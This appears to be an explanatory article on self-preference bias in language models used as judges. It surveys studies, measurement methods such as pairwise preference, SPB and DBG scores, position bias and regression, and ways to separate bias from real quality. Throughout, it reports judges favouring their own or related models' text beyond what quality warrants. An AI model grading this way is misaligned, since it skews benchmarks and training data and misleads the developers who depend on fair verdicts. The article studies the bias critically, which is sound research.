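# Self-preference bias in language models and the effect of fine-tuning data

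## What is self-preference bias in language models?

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a large language model to favour its own writing when it grades text, beyond what the writing's quality warrants. Developers now use models as graders on a large scale, and the grader has often written some of the texts it compares.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models summarise the same news articles: OpenAI's GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 then had to choose the better of two unlabelled summaries of an article, its own and one from another source, and it favoured its own. When 20 human annotators compared the models' summaries in pairs, they chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. GPT-4's summaries were therefore probably a little better, which would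 justify a mild preference for them, but GPT-4's own preference was considerably stronger.

A model's preference for its own responses counts as bias only when it exceeds what their quality justifies. The literature does not always make this distinction. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it judges, but object that the usual way of measuring it mixes bias with quality, because a strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's may be grading accurately.

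In "self-preference", "self" means only that the writer and the grader are the same underlying model, run twice with different prompts. Panickssery and colleagues state that they use the word in an empirical sense and do not assume that a model has any notion of itself. In this sense, a model can favour its own text without being able to recognise it. Whether models can recognise their own text, and whether that ability contributes to the preference, are empirical questions.

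### Judges and where developers use them

A judge is a language model prompted to compare or rate texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three forms of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution. On mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

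Language model judges are useful because they are faster and cheaper than human graders and can assess answers to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer that a program could check. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Benchmarks are the most visible use of model judges. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), for example, introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user questions on which GPT-4-Turbo is the default judge of every competing model. Developers also use judges in training. A judge can pick the better of two answers, and a developer can collect thousands of these picks as preference data to train a model. Reward modelling and constitutional AI can both use judges this way. In reward modelling, one model learns to score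 answers, and its scores are used to train another model. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of written principles. Developers also use judges to filter synthetic data, which is training text written by models, and discard the examples that the judge gives low scores.

The harm from a biased judge depends on how its scores are used. In a benchmark, the bias moves a model a few places up or down the ranking. When the scores are used for training, the next model learns the bias, and Panickssery and colleagues warn that it can grow if a model keeps learning from its own feedback.

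### Three preferences that are easily confused

A judge may favour its own text or text by related models, such as those from the same family or developer. It may also favour machine-written text in general over text by people, which is called pro-synthetic bias. If a judge picks its own summary over a journalist's, that one verdict cannot show whether it favours its own text or machine-written text in general. All three judges in the study by Panickssery and colleagues showed their greatest self-preference when their summaries were compared with human ones, and part of that preference may have been pro-synthetic bias.

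*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separates a model's preference for its own text from a preference for machine text in general by re-analysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025). The experiment used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film plots, each with one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a machine one. For each kind of item, the results form a five-by-five table, with a row for each writer and a column for each chooser. A row has high values if every chooser likes that writer's text, and a column has high values if that chooser favours machine text regardless of which model wrote it. The five diagonal cells cover the cases in which a model judged its own text, so whatever remains there after subtracting the row and column effects is a preference for its own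 text.

The models showed very little preference for their own text over other models' text. On average, they chose their own product descriptions over the human ones in 78.8% of trials, and other models' descriptions over the human ones in 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't show any extra preference for each other's text either, although both come from OpenAI. Yet all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, in 77% to 95% of trials, so models can strongly prefer machine-written text without detectably preferring their own.

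Żatuchin calculates that the design could easily miss an effect of three points or less. The models are several generations old, and the task was to choose among goods and works by their descriptions, which is quite different from grading an answer. The paper is a preprint by a single author with a company affiliation.

Preference for related models is harder to measure, because a study needs several models from each of several families to detect it clearly. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports that in Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, OpenAI's GPT models ranked slightly higher than human preference would put them and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Adding Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro as a second judge reduced the gap. Żatuchin also re-analysed results from Tan and colleagues (2024), in which four models could use either a retrieved passage or a model-written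 one to answer a question. The models favoured their own passages, and favoured passages by models of the same family almost as much. But a model's own passage also repeats the answer the model would already give, so the models may have favoured passages they agreed with rather than passages they wrote. Some papers do not separate self-preference from preference for related models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of pitfalls in model-based grading, describes "LLM narcissism" as a preference for text from the same model family, even where human assessors see no meaningful difference in quality.

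### Fine-tuning, perplexity and the kinds of training data

A judge's preferences come from its training, so further training might change them. The basic method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on a set of prompts with example answers. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answers more probable. Experiments on judges usually start from a released model that already follows instructions, called the untuned model or, in some papers, the "vanilla" model.

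Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only those two. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) used a rank of 16 to fine-tune judges in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. At that rank, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

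Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. If a judge chose the preferred answers, the trained model also learns any bias in those choices.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

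exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens) ),

the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction; a perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to guess between two equally likely tokens. Low perplexity therefore marks text that is familiar to the model. Schaffelder and Gatt measured it for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on answers to everyday questions and instructions. The median was 1.32 on the model's own answers, 2.60 on answers by other models of similar size and 7.04 on answers by people. The order matches that of the three preferences, with one's own text the most familiar and human text the least, which is one reason why researchers suspect that familiarity has something to do with the bias.

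Fine-tuning data differ in who wrote the answers. People write the answers in human data, one model writes them all in single-source synthetic data, and several models write them in multi-source synthetic data. The single source may be the judge itself or a different model. Schaffelder and Gatt used the same questions in all their data sets, taken from Databricks-Dolly-15K, a public collection of questions with human-written answers. The answers in their smallest multi-source set came from Llama-3.1-8B and three models from other developers (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Falcon3-10B).

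"Mixed data" can mean either multi-source synthetic data or a human-synthetic mixture, in which some answers come from people and some from models. The two may affect a judge differently. The perplexities above suggest that other models' answers are only moderately unfamiliar to Llama-3.1-8B, while human answers are much more so. Fine-tuning data from a dozen models may still contain no human text. If unfamiliarity makes a judge rate text lower, multi-source data should mainly affect its preference for its own text over other models' text, while a human-synthetic mixture should also affect its pro-synthetic bias. This is a conjecture that the perplexities alone cannot establish.

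### How researchers came to notice the bias

The first reports came from people checking the automatic grading systems they were building for faults. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, by comparing six models' win rates under different model judges with their win rates under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the data were limited and the differences small, so the researchers could not determine whether the bias existed. They also noted that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which has remained a problem for research on the subject.

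Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) gave a firmer answer that November in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, though about a different kind of grader. Their evaluators were not asked for a verdict; each scored a summary by the probability its underlying model assigned to the words, so more probable summaries scored higher. The study used 20 such evaluators to score summaries from six model families, covering 500 articles from each of two news collections. Scores tended to be highest when the evaluator and writer were the same model, and the effect was stronger when the evaluator saw only the article and no human-written reference summary. In hindsight this is not very surprising, because a model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a score based on those probabilities will tend to favor its own output. A model that is asked to judge quality will not necessarily behave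 this way.

Liu and colleagues found that evaluators built on T5, a Google model, scored summaries by T5 models of other sizes higher than other evaluators did. They also found that evaluators tended to favour summaries by models fine-tuned on the same data as themselves, and that this could matter more than model family. T5 evaluators fine-tuned on one news collection ranked summaries by BART, a Meta model fine-tuned on the same collection, above those by a T5 model without that fine-tuning.

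Researchers began to study the bias in its own right in 2024. Panickssery and colleagues noted that the models in the study by Liu and colleagues differed so much in ability that it was hard to control for the quality of the summaries. They studied prompted judges instead and looked for the cause of the bias. Wataoka and colleagues also investigated the cause that year, and linked the preference to low perplexity. More recent work has returned to the question that Zheng and colleagues left open, and has found less bias than the early reports suggested. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer only because it cannot solve the question, in which case it would also vote for another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared judges' votes in these two situations and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings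 remained statistically significant. The direction of the bias also varies. Of the 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own text, 9 favoured the text of others and 3 were close to neutral.

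## How is the bias measured with pairwise judgements?

In a pairwise test, researchers show the judge model two texts written for the same task, one by the judge itself and one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote them. They record how strongly the judge favours its own text. Many factors can affect a single choice, so they repeat the test on a hundred or more tasks and average the results.

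### From two texts to a preference score

The judge receives both texts in one prompt, the first labelled A and the second B. Schaffelder and Gatt told their judges to write only the letter of the text "of higher quality". They did not define quality or allow ties. Chen and colleagues asked a narrower question, about either helpfulness or truthfulness, depending on the data set.

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probabilities of "A" and "B" show how close the decision was, which the letter alone does not. A judge usually gives some probability to other tokens too, for example to a word that would begin an explanation, so researchers rescale the two that matter:

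S_A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), and S_B = 1 − S_A.

S_A is the preference score of text A. A score of 0.5 means that the judge is equally likely to choose either text, and a score near 1 means that it is almost certain to choose A. A drawback of the rescaling is that the score doesn't show how likely the judge was to answer with a letter at all. Probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18 give a score of 0.80, but so do 0.008 and 0.002.

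The researchers then run the prompt again with the texts in the opposite order and average the two scores. Suppose the judge's own text comes first, as A, and the judge gives A a probability of 0.72 and B a probability of 0.18. The score of its own text is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. In the second run its own text is B, and the judge gives each letter 0.45, so the score is 0.50. The average, 0.65, is the judge's preference score for its own text in this pair.

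With judgements in both orders, we can separate the judge's preference from the effect of position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) treats the log-odds of a choice as the sum of a preference between the texts and a position effect, which changes sign when the texts swap places. In the example, the odds in favour of the judge's own text are 4 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. A preference of 2 to 1 explains both results if coming first doubles a text's odds and coming second halves them. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a score of 0.67, slightly above the average of 0.65.

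The gap grows with the position effect. If coming first multiplied the odds by 20 instead of 2, the same preference would give scores of 0.98 and 0.09, which average 0.53. Plain averaging therefore understates the preference of a judge with a strong position bias. Fine-tuning could also change a judge's preference score by changing only its position bias.

### The SPB score and pro-synthetic bias

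Schaffelder and Gatt compared summaries of 100 news articles from five sources: four models, including the judge's own, and the original human writers. Each article gives ten pairs, so the two orders make 2,000 judgements. They averaged the preference scores of each source over all its comparisons and calculated two differences:

SPB score = mean preference score of the judge model's text − mean preference score of other models' text

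Pro-synthetic bias = mean preference score of all model-written text − mean preference score of human-written text

A positive SPB score means that the judge favoured its own text more than it favoured text by the other models, a negative score means that it favoured their text more, and zero means that it favoured both equally. A positive score for pro-synthetic bias means that the judge preferred model-written text to human text, and a negative score means the reverse. Both scores also include any real difference in quality between the texts, so they do not measure bias alone.

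Neither measure can reach 1 in this design, because the two scores in each pair add up to 1. If a judge rejects every human summary but has no preference among the models, each model averages 0.625 and the human summaries average 0. The judge's SPB score is then 0, and its pro-synthetic bias is 0.625, the highest possible value. If the judge also chose its own summary every time, its SPB score would be 0.5. An SPB score of 0.25 is therefore a larger effect than it may look. SPB scores are also easy to confuse with preference scores, because a preference score of 0.65 against a single opponent is the same result as a difference of 0.30.

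### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a text because it comes first or second. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed each pair of texts in both orders and counted how often the judge changed its choice. GPT-4 did so for 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 58% and Llama 2 for 89%. A judge that changes its choice has picked the same position both times, so if each pair had been shown in only one order, Llama 2's choice would have depended mostly on that order.

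Reversals remain common in some newer models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three fairly small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four larger open-weight judges from an older generation. These reversed 55.4% of their choices overall, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2.

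An indecisive judge would also reverse some of its choices. Awuni and colleagues consider a judge that ignores the order and picks the text it prefers with probability p, independently in each run. Its two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5, so a higher rate suggests that the order affects the verdict. They also consider a judge that ignores the content and picks the first text with probability q. This judge reverses its choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. By the same formula, Llama 2's 89% in the earlier study would mean that it picked the same position about 94% of the time. GPT-4's 25% could be due to indecision alone.

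The size of position bias varies even between models from one developer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. With so few questions, GPT-4.1-mini's result is compatible with no overall position bias.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) instead calls position bias negligible in current models. He tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the share of choices for the first text exceeded the share for the second by at most 0.04. But the two texts in his position test were identical, and the judges could declare a tie. A judge can easily recognize that identical texts deserve a tie and still follow the order when it must choose between two different texts of similar quality, as in most measurements of self-preference. His result therefore does not contradict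 the high reversal rates and gives little reason to skip the second run.

### What to do with a reversal

Researchers handle reversals in different ways, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a judge's own text scores 0.80 when it comes first and 0.48 when it comes second. The judge picks its own text in the first run and the other text in the second.

| Rule | Result for this pair | Effect on the measurement |
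|---|---|---|
| Average the two scores | 0.64 | Keeps the strength of the preference |
| Average, then name a winner | 1 | Turns a slight preference into a full win |
| Count the reversal as a tie | 0.5 | Pulls the result towards no preference |
| Count own text only if it wins in both orders | 0 | Lowers the rate at which the judge picks itself |
| Discard the pair | none | Keeps only the pairs with consistent verdicts |

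Panickssery and colleagues averaged the scores, which retains information even when the judge picks the same letter twice. This matters a lot for Llama 2, which distinguishes its own text from the others mostly through small shifts in probability between two runs that give the same letter. They also tried discarding all reversed pairs and still found self-preference, but for Llama 2 this leaves only about a tenth of the data. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores and counted the text with the higher average as the winner, so their results are win rates and don't show how narrow each win was.

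Awuni and colleagues show how much the treatment of reversals can change the result. They studied judges' preference for other models in the same family, and no judge assessed its own text, but the arithmetic is the same for self-preference. When reversals counted as ties, judges from the same family as a text's author gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Discarding the reversed pairs raised the difference to 21.1 points. More than half the pairs were reversed and had added nothing to the first figure, so removing them would raise it to about 15 points if reversals were spread evenly. The rest of the increase arises because Qwen reversed less often than Gemma and so contributed more of the remaining pairs. Discarding can also favour pairs in which one text is clearly better. The researchers therefore do not treat 21.1 as a corrected estimate.

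*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses the strictest rule, which counts a judge's choice of its own text only if the judge makes it in both orders. The measure compares how often this happens with how often the judge picks one designated text from a pair by other models, again in both orders. A judge that never changed its choice when the order changed would pick the designated text about half the time. Llama-3.2-3B picked it in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and picked its own text in 0.7% as well. The near-zero difference makes the model one of the three judges close to neutral in that study, but this is weak evidence of impartiality because the model hardly ever made the same choice in both orders.

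Some commercial models return only the chosen letter, without probabilities. For the outside models that supplied their standard of quality, Chen and colleagues handled this by giving the chosen letter a probability of 1 and the other letter 0. A pair's score, averaged over both orders, can then be only 0, 0.5 or 1. This is the same as counting reversals as ties, so a weak preference disappears whenever the position effect is strong enough to decide both runs. A judge without probabilities can therefore appear less biased than an otherwise identical judge with them. Researchers can recover part of the lost information by running the same prompt many times and counting the letters, but this costs more.

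### Rating one text at a time

A judge can also rate each text separately, usually from 1 to 5. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, instead of using only the rating the judge wrote. For example, if a judge assigns a probability of 50% to 4 and 50% to 5, the rating is 4.5. To compare the ratings with pairwise scores, they divided the rating of the judge's own text by the sum of the two texts' ratings.

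This conversion makes differences between ratings look small. Ratings of 4.5 and 4.0 give a score of 0.53, and even the extreme ratings of 5 and 1 give only 0.83. Llama 2 rated texts from all sources about the same, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference.

Schaffelder and Gatt used both pairwise judgements and separate ratings on the same summaries. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-70B had an average pairwise preference score of 0.80 for its own summaries and 0.72 for those by Qwen2.5-72B. When it rated summaries separately, it gave its own an average of 4.40 and Qwen's 4.56. Its bias against human summaries appeared with both methods but was much weaker in the ratings. Human summaries almost never won a pairwise comparison, but their average rating was 3.32.

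Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that all the models write competent summaries, which earn similar ratings, and that a forced choice reveals small differences between them. If a judge finds its own text slightly better every time, it can choose that text in every comparison even though its ratings hardly differ. A high preference score therefore means that the judge chooses its own text consistently or confidently, not that it considers the text much better. This explanation does not account for the higher ratings that Llama gave to Qwen, so the two methods may partly measure different things.

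Forced choices between A and B also cannot reveal how often an evaluator would have declared a tie, as Zhang and colleagues prove. A judge that picks its own text in 60% of pairs may have a mild preference throughout, or it may prefer its own text in a fifth of the pairs and choose at random in the rest. A tie option would help distinguish these cases.

Rating each text separately avoids the question of which text comes first, but order can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores depended on the order within the rubric, the list of criteria the judge applies. Even for the judge with the least bias, a fixed order and a balanced mix of orders led to different top-ranked answers in 21% to 38% of cases.

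### A check that needs no gold judgement

To decide whether a judge favours its own text too much, researchers usually need a gold judgement, which is an outside verdict on which text is better. In the first version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues point out that comparing two judges can reveal some self-preference without one. Two models judge the same pairs, each containing one text from each model, and each judge's preference scores for its own texts are averaged. If the judges agree, the two averages add up to 1, regardless of the texts' quality. For example, one judge might give its own texts an average of 0.70, and the other would give its own 0.30 because it also prefers the first judge's texts.

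Now suppose the second judge gives its own text 0.45. The sum is 1.15, although the second judge still scores the other model's text slightly higher. The excess of 0.15 is the difference between the two judges' scores for the same text, so the quality of the text cancels out. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1 for every pair of models they tested. The final version of the paper leaves out this argument and relies on a comparison with human annotators.

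The same idea works for larger groups. In their panel of four judges, Awuni and colleagues compared the support a text received from a judge of its own family with the support it received from the other judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank outside judges gave it.

A sum above 1 does not show which judge is biased, and it can occur when only one of them is. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of cases, and Llama preferred its own in 50.0%, giving a sum of 1.023. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, and only Llama favoured its own. These differences are small for a sample of 500 instructions.

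The check also does not explain why the judges disagree. One model may write in lists and prefer lists, while the other writes and prefers plain paragraphs. Each would then favour its own text because of the text's style.

A sum of exactly 1 does not rule out bias either. If two texts are equally good but both judges give the first model's text 0.70, the first judge favours itself and the second favours its rival by the same amount. The scores they give their own texts, 0.70 and 0.30, still add up to 1, so the check does not detect their shared error. This could happen if the second model had learned from the first model's answers. The check also cannot detect pro-synthetic bias, because the people who wrote the human texts do not act as judges.

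## How can bias be told apart from a correct preference for better text?

A model that writes better answers than the models it is compared with should prefer its own answers most of the time. Suppose a judge picks its own text in 80% of comparisons with a weaker model. If its text is better in 80% of the pairs, the judge may have made no mistakes. If its text is better in only 60%, the 20-point difference needs an explanation.

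To tell bias apart from a correct preference, researchers have measured the quality of the texts with panels of other models, human ratings and questions whose answers a program can check. Even with a perfect outside standard, a model that wrongly votes for its own text may be bad at judging rather than biased towards its own writing.

### Subtracting a gold judgement

In *Beyond the Surface*, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with gold judgements from a panel of other models. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) rests on a simple model of how a judge chooses. Every answer has a true quality, and the judge's score for it equals that quality plus a bias. The model assumes that the bias is zero for all answers except the judge's own. Let δ be the quality of the judge's answer minus the quality of the opponent's, and let b be the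 bias. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the judge votes for its own answer with probability

σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability: zero becomes 0.5, and large positive numbers come close to 1. An unbiased judge would vote for the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference over all instructions:

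DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

A positive score means the judge votes for its own answers more often than their quality warrants, and a negative score means it underrates them.

With a bias of b = 0.5, the judge votes for its own answer in 62% of cases instead of 50% when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), a DBG score of 12 points. When its own answer is much better (δ = 3), it votes for it in 97.1% of cases instead of 95.3%, a score of only 1.8 points. Subtracting the gold judgement removes the votes that quality explains, but the score still depends on how evenly matched the models are. For a small bias, the score is roughly the average of σ′(δ) · b, where σ′ is the slope of the curve σ. The curve is steepest when the answers are equally good and nearly flat when they are very unequal.

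In published comparisons, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, each judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen chose its own in 62.8% of cases and the panel chose Qwen's in 60.2%, a DBG score of 2.6 points. For QwQ the figures were 93.0% and 92.4%, a score of 0.6. QwQ's score is less than a quarter of Qwen's, but the excess is nearly the same when measured in log-odds, at 0.11 for Qwen and 0.09 for QwQ. QwQ's DBG score is lower because its answers were so much better than Llama's that there was little room for a higher one.

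Nobody can observe δ, so the researchers estimated the gold term from the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested judges from other model families so that no panel member would grade text from its own family. Their scores count wins, so they match the formula only when most probabilities are near 0 or 1.

The DBG score is only as accurate as the panel's verdicts. To check the panel, the researchers had people compare answers by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to 100 instructions. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of cases and the panel did so in 66%, but they agreed on only 74% of individual items, and chance alone would produce 54% agreement at those win rates. With so few items, the human win rate has a standard error of about five points, so the check could not have detected a panel bias of two or three points, which is as large as many of the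 DBG scores for bigger models. The check also compared two Llama models, whereas many of the bias measurements compare models from different developers, whose styles probably differ more.

Subtracting the panel's preference for a judge's answers from the judge's own can change whether the judge appears biased. Qwen2.5-72B narrowly preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's (52.3%), but the panel preferred them slightly more (54.5%), so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points.

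Larger models generally had lower DBG scores. When the researchers paired Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters with Llama-3.1-70B, the score was 41.7% for the smallest judge and 2.1% for the one with 14 billion parameters. All the models above 7 billion had much lower scores than the smaller ones. Llama models without instruction training showed a similar pattern in a different pairing, with 21.6% at 8 billion parameters and 0.4% at 70 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models follow instructions and judge quality better, and recommend them as judges.

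If that explanation is right, though, the scores of the small models may not measure self-preference. The formula assumes that the judge's choices reflect the true quality gap plus a bias. But a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones will pick its own about half the time. If the panel prefers that judge's answers in only 8.3% of pairs, random choice alone gives a DBG score of 50 − 8.3 = 41.7 points. Random errors lower a strong model's score, because they mostly lead it to reject its own answers when those are better.

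Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues then used the score to test whether rewriting answers in a common style, or training two models on the same data, reduces the bias. These before-and-after comparisons have the same difficulty if the change also affects how well the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

### Separating bias from quality by regression

Human ratings can replace the panel, but simple subtraction works badly when judges rate texts on a scale. A lenient judge gives everybody high ratings, including itself, so its ratings of its own texts exceed the human ones even if it favours nobody. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by estimating leniency and bias together in a linear regression. In words, their equation is

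judge's rating = constant + judge's leniency + β · human rating + γ · own + λ · family + effect of the criterion + error.

The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model of the same family wrote it. The coefficient β measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ones. The self-bias is γ, the extra rating the judge gives its own text when the human rating and everything else in the equation are the same. For instance, with β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and no leniency, a judge would rate a text that humans rated 0.5 at 0.40 if another model wrote it and at 0.65 if the judge wrote it. This method works even if the judge's texts are better or worse on average, since the term β · human rating accounts for that difference.

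For the study, nine models wrote answers and summaries for 596 prompts, 5,364 texts in all. Three trained people and the same nine models rated the texts on six criteria, such as helpfulness and logical correctness. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own texts, mainly because it gave them low ratings for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher ratings to texts by other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

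The effects are small in absolute terms, but most average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1, and the difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is about as large as the self-bias. When scores are this close, the choice of judge could determine which model ranks higher.

Noise in the human ratings is the main weakness. Agreement between raters was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. All three raters gave the same rating in 81% of cases, but mostly because they rated nearly all texts highly. Noisy ratings pull the estimate of β towards zero, and the regression then counts part of a real quality difference as self-bias. Suppose a judge's texts are really better by 0.05 and the true β is 0.8, so they deserve scores 0.04 higher. If noise halves the estimated β, the regression explains only 0.02 of this and adds the other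 0.02 to γ, an error as large as the self-bias itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise can inflate their estimates in this way.

Controlling for length hardly changed the results. Removing the weakest models made the self-bias slightly smaller, but it remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most useful check replaced the human ratings with ratings from a model family that had been removed from the comparison. The pattern stayed much the same, so the result does not depend on these particular human raters. But the models that supplied the new ratings may favor the same kinds of text as the judge, so this check does not fully answer the objection about noise.

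The regression also counts any preference that the judge does not share with the human raters, such as a preference for lists, as self-bias if the judge's own texts have the preferred feature. This is a bias whatever its cause if the goal is a fair ranking, but finding out whether authorship itself matters would require separating its effect from that of such preferences.

### Questions with checkable answers

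An answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution can be checked without a panel or raters. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Wei-Lin Chen (who did not work on the DBG score), Wei and colleagues, used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and programming tasks (MBPP+), where a program runs the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

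The main measures use only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct. A vote for one's own answer is legitimate self-preference if that answer is correct and illegitimate self-preference if it is wrong. (The paper calls the latter "harmful".) Two percentages summarise them:

legitimate share = votes for one's own correct answers / all votes for one's own answers

illegitimate rate = votes for one's own wrong answers / all questions that only the opponent answered correctly

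The results, averaged over the seven opponents, are as follows for three of the judges.

| Judge | Measure | Mathematics | Factual questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate share | 76.1% | 61.2% | 48.5% |
| | Illegitimate rate | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Legitimate share | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% |
| | Illegitimate rate | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Legitimate share | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
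| | Illegitimate rate | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

In mathematics, 97.3% of Qwen's votes for itself were right, but it also voted for itself in 86.2% of the cases in which it was wrong. These figures are compatible because the first is a percentage of its votes for itself and the second is a percentage of the cases in which it was wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 95 of 100 such questions, and votes for itself on 93 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself are legitimate, or 96%, but its illegitimate rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

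The legitimate share therefore doesn't measure how well the model judges. It is high in this example because the model answers well. A judge that always voted for itself would also reach 95%, and so would one that tossed a coin.

The claim that better writers are better judges has a similar problem. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.795, 0.708 and 0.899 on the three data sets between a model's accuracy in answering and its accuracy in judging. But one of the two answers is always the judge's own, and a strong model's own answer is usually the correct one, so models that always chose their own answers would also produce a strong positive correlation. Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct answer in 92.4% of the mathematics comparisons, but in at most 13.8% of those where its own answer was wrong. A better test of whether strong models are good judges would have them compare answers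 they did not write.

The illegitimate rate does not have this flaw, because it covers only cases in which the judge should have voted against itself. On mathematics and factual questions, it tended to rise with the judge's ability: stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to vote for the ones they made. For the strongest models, however, the rate is calculated from very few cases. Qwen's 86.2% is an unweighted average of 100% against five opponents, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A weak opponent rarely solves a problem that Qwen fails, so some of the 100% figures may come from only a handful of problems, yet each counts as much as the GPT-4o figure. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had 20 usable cases for Qwen, and its average vote for its own wrong answers was 54.1%.

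The treatment of ties is another source of uncertainty. The judges could declare a tie, and Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's in only six of the 500 mathematics comparisons (1.2%). Its illegitimate rate against GPT-4o is 36.3%, a percentage that no count of six votes or fewer can give. The illegitimate rate must therefore treat ties differently from the overall rate of votes for oneself. The paper compares the two rates when it sets Qwen2.5-72B's illegitimate rate of 86% beside its overall rate of 55%, and this difference makes the comparison unsafe.

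### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

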